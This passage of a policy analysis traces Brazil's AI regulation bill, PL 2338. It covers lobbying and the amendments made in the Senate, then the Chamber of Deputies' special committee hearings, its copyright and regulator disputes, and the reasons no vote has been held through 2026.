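The evidence that technology companies brought about the changes is weaker, though plausible. Núcleo's anonymous sources credited the companies with the changes. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do PL 2338* (2024) accused traditional industry and the big technology companies of trying to dilute the bill. It said they wanted to delete the copyright chapter, exempt more development and prototyping from impact assessments, and remove the rule on algorithms that hold people's attention on internet platforms. Brasil de Fato blamed lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, along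 with resistance from the right and far right, for an earlier failure to vote in committee. Data Privacy Brasil and Brasil de Fato both favoured regulation, so neither was neutral.

The amendments may also have been coordinated. Pontes, Rogério and Oliveira, who came from two parties, separately asked Gomes to remove the same *encarregado* requirement. Lobbyists often give several legislators the same draft, which would explain the overlap, but the senators could also have worked together without them.

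Comparing what industry wanted with what it got does not show whether the companies or the Liberal Party brought about the changes, because both won and lost on much the same points. Platforms came off the high-risk list and the exemption for testing grew, but the copyright chapter survived. Musicians, actors and writers had campaigned for that chapter, and Randolfe Rodrigues read the committee a long list of supporters that included Caetano Veloso, Gilberto Gil and Fernanda Torres. Nobody as famous defended the rule on recommendation systems. Rogério and Portinho, like the companies, had wanted to change the copyright provisions.

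Most likely, right-wing senators forced the changes on speech, with companies also pressing for them. No public evidence shows whether the senators would have acted without the companies' pressure. Business probably deserves more credit for the lighter assessments, because they came earlier, had little to do with speech, and addressed complaints that trade associations had been making since 2023.

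### Criticism of the result

Data Privacy Brasil called the attempts to dilute the bill "extremely worrying". Other supporters were more resigned. Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a network of digital-rights groups, said the text guaranteed the minimum for the safe use of AI and urged senators to pass it, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The critic who had described the deal with Gomes's base thought the cuts might prove harmless because information integrity was still a foundation of the law. That was optimistic, since this provision could not replace the impact assessment that platforms no longer had to carry out.

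Rogério defended the result as achieving "in good measure" a balance between regulating AI and leaving it free to develop. He accepted that opponents might reopen the question on the floor. His case is strongest against the ground about democracy and pluralism, because it gave regulators very wide discretion.

It is weaker against the entry on platforms. Gomes found that entry too generic, but he could have narrowed it to particular harms, such as those to children. Removing it is also hard to reconcile with his argument for an open list. He had warned that companies with risky but unlisted uses would gain an unfair advantage, and Article 77 gives platforms that advantage until Congress passes another law.

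## How has the opposition continued in the Chamber of Deputies?

Right-wing opposition to Bill 2338 has been much quieter in the Chamber than it was in the Senate, and there is little public record of it. The two deputies who stand out are Gustavo Gayer of the Liberal Party, who ran a seminar where four of the five main speakers criticised the bill, and Adriana Ventura of Novo, who seems to have requested hearings on its economic costs. Neither appears to have campaigned against the bill as Eduardo Girão did.

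The bill has nonetheless stalled. It went to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the Senado Federal log, and there was no report of a vote by early December 2026.

### The special committee

Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ordered a special committee for the bill in April 2025. The members named in Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025) included six from the Liberal Party: Gayer, Bia Kicis, Caroline de Toni, Mario Frias, Nikolas Ferreira and Luiz Philippe de Orleans e Bragança. Marcel van Hattem had a full seat for Novo, with Ventura as an alternate, and Kim Kataguiri sat for União Brasil. Several of them are well-known critics of internet regulation, but a seat on the committee does not show that they opposed this bill.

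The committee began work on 20 May under Luisa Canziani of the centrist PSD. The company blog Brownpipe reported that Ventura became first vice-chair, Reginaldo Lopes of the PT second, and Gayer third. As in the Senate, the politician in charge of the text was from the right: the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, belongs to the right-wing Progressistas. Motta belongs to Republicanos, the party of two of the four senators who had declared their opposition to the bill.

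Special committees usually have the equivalent of 40 plenary sessions to finish their work, and the Chamber can extend this (Congresso em Foco, 2025). Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) called for public hearings from June to September 2025, as well as seminars, followed by a report, a debate and a vote.

### From censorship to cost

The first requests for hearings were mostly about economics and regulation. Of the first ten in a list published in May by the technology news site Capital Digital (2025), only request 9 mentioned free expression, along with the freedom to do business. Its proposed witnesses included the Instituto Livre Mercado, the Brazilian AI association and the constitutional lawyer André Marsiglia. The other nine requests covered competitiveness, compliance, foreign models of regulation, supervised testing of new products, and the effects on health, education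 and farming.

The list does not name the authors, but Ventura probably wrote request 6, on balancing safety and competitiveness. In a later transcript, Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), request 6 is the lowest-numbered in a group of requests, and her name comes first among the authors. The first ten requests follow much the same template, so she may have written all of them, including the one on free expression.

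The hearings had a similar emphasis. In *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, written for Data Privacy Brasil, Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) classified the speakers by sector. They found that 33.1 per cent came from the private sector, 27.7 per cent from government, 21.6 per cent from civil society, and 15 per cent from the scientific and technical community. At the 12 August hearing on national competitiveness, two-thirds of the speakers came from the private sector and none from civil society.

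The hearings mainly covered innovation and regulation, infrastructure and data centres, fundamental rights, copyright, and governance. Under fundamental rights, the study's summary mentions privacy, discrimination and children, but not free expression. This omission is weak evidence that the bill's critics had changed their argument, because the committee set the topics in advance and the study does not name the speakers.

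Gayer's seminar, held in Goiânia on 7 November 2025, offers better evidence. Two of the Chamber's legislative consultants, Carneiro and Fernandes, in *Informação Técnica*, summarised it. Gayer opened by saying that the committee wanted a law that would maximise AI's benefits, keep its risks away and make Brazil fertile ground for investment. After the first talk he asked the speakers three questions:

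- What criteria should define risk?
- Should companies pay for mining content that is publicly available on the internet?
- How should the law, or the committee, deal with possible ideological alignment in the training of AI?

Only the last question, in which Gayer asked about political bias in the AI itself, is close to the censorship dispute. Senators had feared that the state would make platforms suppress what people write. Marcos Rogério's objection to "information integrity" would also apply to a legal duty to keep AI neutral, because somebody would have to decide which answers were biased. The summary does not record Gayer proposing such a duty.

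Rodolfo Fücher of ABES, the software companies' association, linked the question to what social media show their users. He thought a specific law should cover this, not a general one on AI. Article 77 of the Senate's text already leaves the regulation of online content to specific legislation.

Most of the seminar was about the burden the bill would place on businesses. Eliomar Araújo de Lima, who coordinates an AI centre at the Federal University of Goiás, said the bill "protects well, but innovates little". He objected that it held small and large businesses to the same standard and would make developers deal with several regulators. Joel Matos of the Instituto Euvaldo Lodi, an industry body, warned that compulsory impact assessments would delay innovation and that publishing them in full could expose trade secrets. Gabriela Farina, a public policy manager at OpenAI, said the bill's definition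 of high-risk systems was vague and could create legal uncertainty, especially for start-ups.

OpenAI's participation was a change from the Senate debate. Martins reported that technology companies avoided opposing the bill in public during that debate, while sympathetic senators and outside experts made the companies' arguments. Farina did not reject regulation, though, and asked for rules proportionate to real risks. No artists' association or digital-rights group gave a talk at the seminar.

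### American and European examples

Fücher drew most heavily on foreign examples. He praised "agile" regulation in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, and said the European model had driven investment away. He preferred Bill 21/2020, the Chamber's earlier, lighter bill, because it relied more on principles and existing laws.

Fücher also cited measures to encourage AI in the United States, China and the European Union, especially by simplifying rules. He cannot have meant the European Commission's proposal to delay the AI Act's high-risk rules, which came twelve days after the seminar. The summary does not record Gayer mentioning American policy or the loosening of European rules.

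In February 2025, Martins reported that civil society groups expected opposition politicians and technology companies to put more pressure on the Chamber. Donald Trump had just returned to office, and Mark Zuckerberg had promised to work with him against governments that Meta accused of censorship. In the committee's papers, companies ask for lighter rules, but no Liberal Party or Novo deputies cite Trump's position as an argument against the bill.

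### How supporters replied

On 10 September 2025 the committee held a hearing on generative AI, copyright and information integrity. Ventura was among the deputies who had requested it, but nobody from Novo or the Liberal Party spoke in the round for members. Apart from Ribeiro, the only deputies who did were Pedro Uczai and Denise Pessôa, both of the PT.

João Brant, the digital policy secretary in the president's communications office, defended information integrity as part of free expression. He traced it to Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the article Rogério had based his objection on. He also pointed out that the United States and France had led the OECD's work on the idea. However, the US government that had supported the work left office in January 2025, a month after the OECD adopted its recommendation.

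Brant said that the bill should not deal with disinformation and that he was sure the Chamber would follow the Senate on this. But he wanted stronger rules on deepfakes, including a ban on intimate images made without consent and some responsibility for AI companies whose systems produce criminal fakes. He noted that scammers had used images of politicians on both sides, including Nikolas Ferreira and the finance minister, Fernando Haddad.

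His proposal would protect satire, parody and criticism, and he wanted it to cover only serious crimes. These limits make it easier to defend against a charge of censorship than a duty to protect information integrity, but it would still bring some rules about content back into the bill.

Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders went further, asking the deputies to keep information integrity as a foundation of the law, classify AI systems that provide access to news as high-risk, and delete Article 77. In response to fears of restrictions, she said high-risk systems could continue to operate, but with stronger measures to reduce harm. Her proposals would undo the main changes that right-wing senators had won.

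Ribeiro told the hearing that he favoured regulating everything, by which he meant making rules, not prohibiting or restricting. He complained that people treat any proposed regulation as an attempt to curtail citizens' rights. When he went through the speakers' requests, he said Article 77 came from the "Big Techs amendment", although it began as an amendment by Rogério. He did not promise to delete the article. He also said that parts of the debate on journalism and information integrity involved search engines and other services outside the bill's main subject.

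Uczai was also cautious, despite his concern about disinformation. He said that regulating social networks was a difficult subject in the Brazilian parliament and suggested that the committee deal with AI for now. Some of the bill's supporters on the left were therefore reluctant to reopen the dispute over platforms.

### The copyright dispute

Copyright is a harder technical problem for the committee. At the same hearing, Sérgio Branco of ITS Rio explained how requiring companies to pay for the copyrighted works they use to train AI could fail. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, applies the law of the country where an author claims protection. If Brazil made training expensive, companies could train their systems in a country that required no payment. A Brazilian author who objected would have to sue there, under that country's rules.

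Branco suggested generally allowing text and data mining, with payment when copyright holders opt out or the material needs a licence, as paywalled articles do. He also noted that the bill would pay rights holders, who are not always the creators of the work.

Brant answered that companies could also train abroad under an opt-out system. He said copyright holders in Europe had found that opting out did not work because the companies were so much more powerful. Carla Egydio of Ajor, the digital journalism association, argued that a law without a copyright chapter would be weak or incomplete and would leave the question to the courts. She gave the committee a letter from 40 organisations.

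Diogo Cortiz, a professor at the Catholic university PUC-SP, raised another difficulty with the bill's duty to disclose protected content. A developer can list the works in a training set, but many AI systems now also search the web when a user asks a question, and the developer cannot know in advance which articles the system will use. Cortiz thought payment might be easier in these cases, because a system can record the sources it consults for each answer. Ribeiro admitted he did not know how the law should treat search engines.

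Industry raised its own objections at Gayer's seminar, where Fücher said it was technically impossible to list and license every item of training data. Deleting the copyright section was still possible in July 2026, when the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB) addressed the question in *Indicação 76/2026* (2026). Some right-wing politicians have shared industry's doubts, but the committee would have had to solve the problems Branco and Cortiz raised even if the right had not opposed the bill.

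### Why has there been no vote?

Consultation continued until at least late November 2025. The hearings ended in September, as planned, and from October the committee held seminars around the country, including Gayer's. Luizianne Lins of the PT led the opening of one in Fortaleza on 24 November, which Carneiro and Fernandes summarised in another *Informação Técnica*. Deputies from both sides ran seminars, so the seminars are poor evidence that the right was obstructing the bill.

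Ribeiro also had to decide whether to create a new regulator or strengthen the data protection and telecommunications agencies, and whether companies should pay copyright holders for training or only for commercial use. Rodrigues and colleagues found that the hearings had settled neither question.

Esperidião Amin, a right-wing senator, had objected to the SIA in the Senate on valid constitutional grounds, which led Gomes to leave its creation to the executive. The government then prepared a separate bill to set it up, adding another step to the process. According to a May 2026 opinion article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), Bill 2338 was due back on the Chamber's agenda alongside the government's bill.

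On 9 June 2026, Motta ruled out a vote that week. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) quotes his reasons: Ribeiro's report was not ready, other business was blocking the agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate. *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (Correio do Povo, 2026) also reports that the vote depended on agreement with the Senate.

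Agreement matters because any changes by the deputies must go back to the senators, who can reject them and restore their own wording. None of Motta's reasons concerned censorship or resistance from the Liberal Party or Novo. These parties may have pressured Ribeiro in private, and a rapporteur who expects to lose a vote has good reason to delay a report. But the unresolved questions about copyright and the regulator are enough to explain much of the delay.

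Meanwhile, the Chamber's science committee approved narrower AI bills. On 23 June 2026 it backed a consumer bill that would require companies to disclose their use of AI and would let people request human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). David Soares, who wrote that text, also sat on the special committee for Bill 2338. In August the science committee approved another bill that would apply data protection rules to the data AI systems use, as Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026) reported. These bills overlap with Bill 2338, but neither report presents them as an attempt to replace it.

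By then the campaign for the October elections was under way. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported on 25 August that Ribeiro was still the rapporteur and still had the bill on his agenda. No finished text or vote has been reported since the elections, so the bill appears to remain with the special committee.

The newly elected Chamber takes office on 1 February 2027. Bill 2338 will not lapse then, because the Chamber's rules exempt bills that came from the Senate. The special committee will end, however, so if it has not voted by then, the new deputies will have to set up another committee or take the bill straight to the floor.
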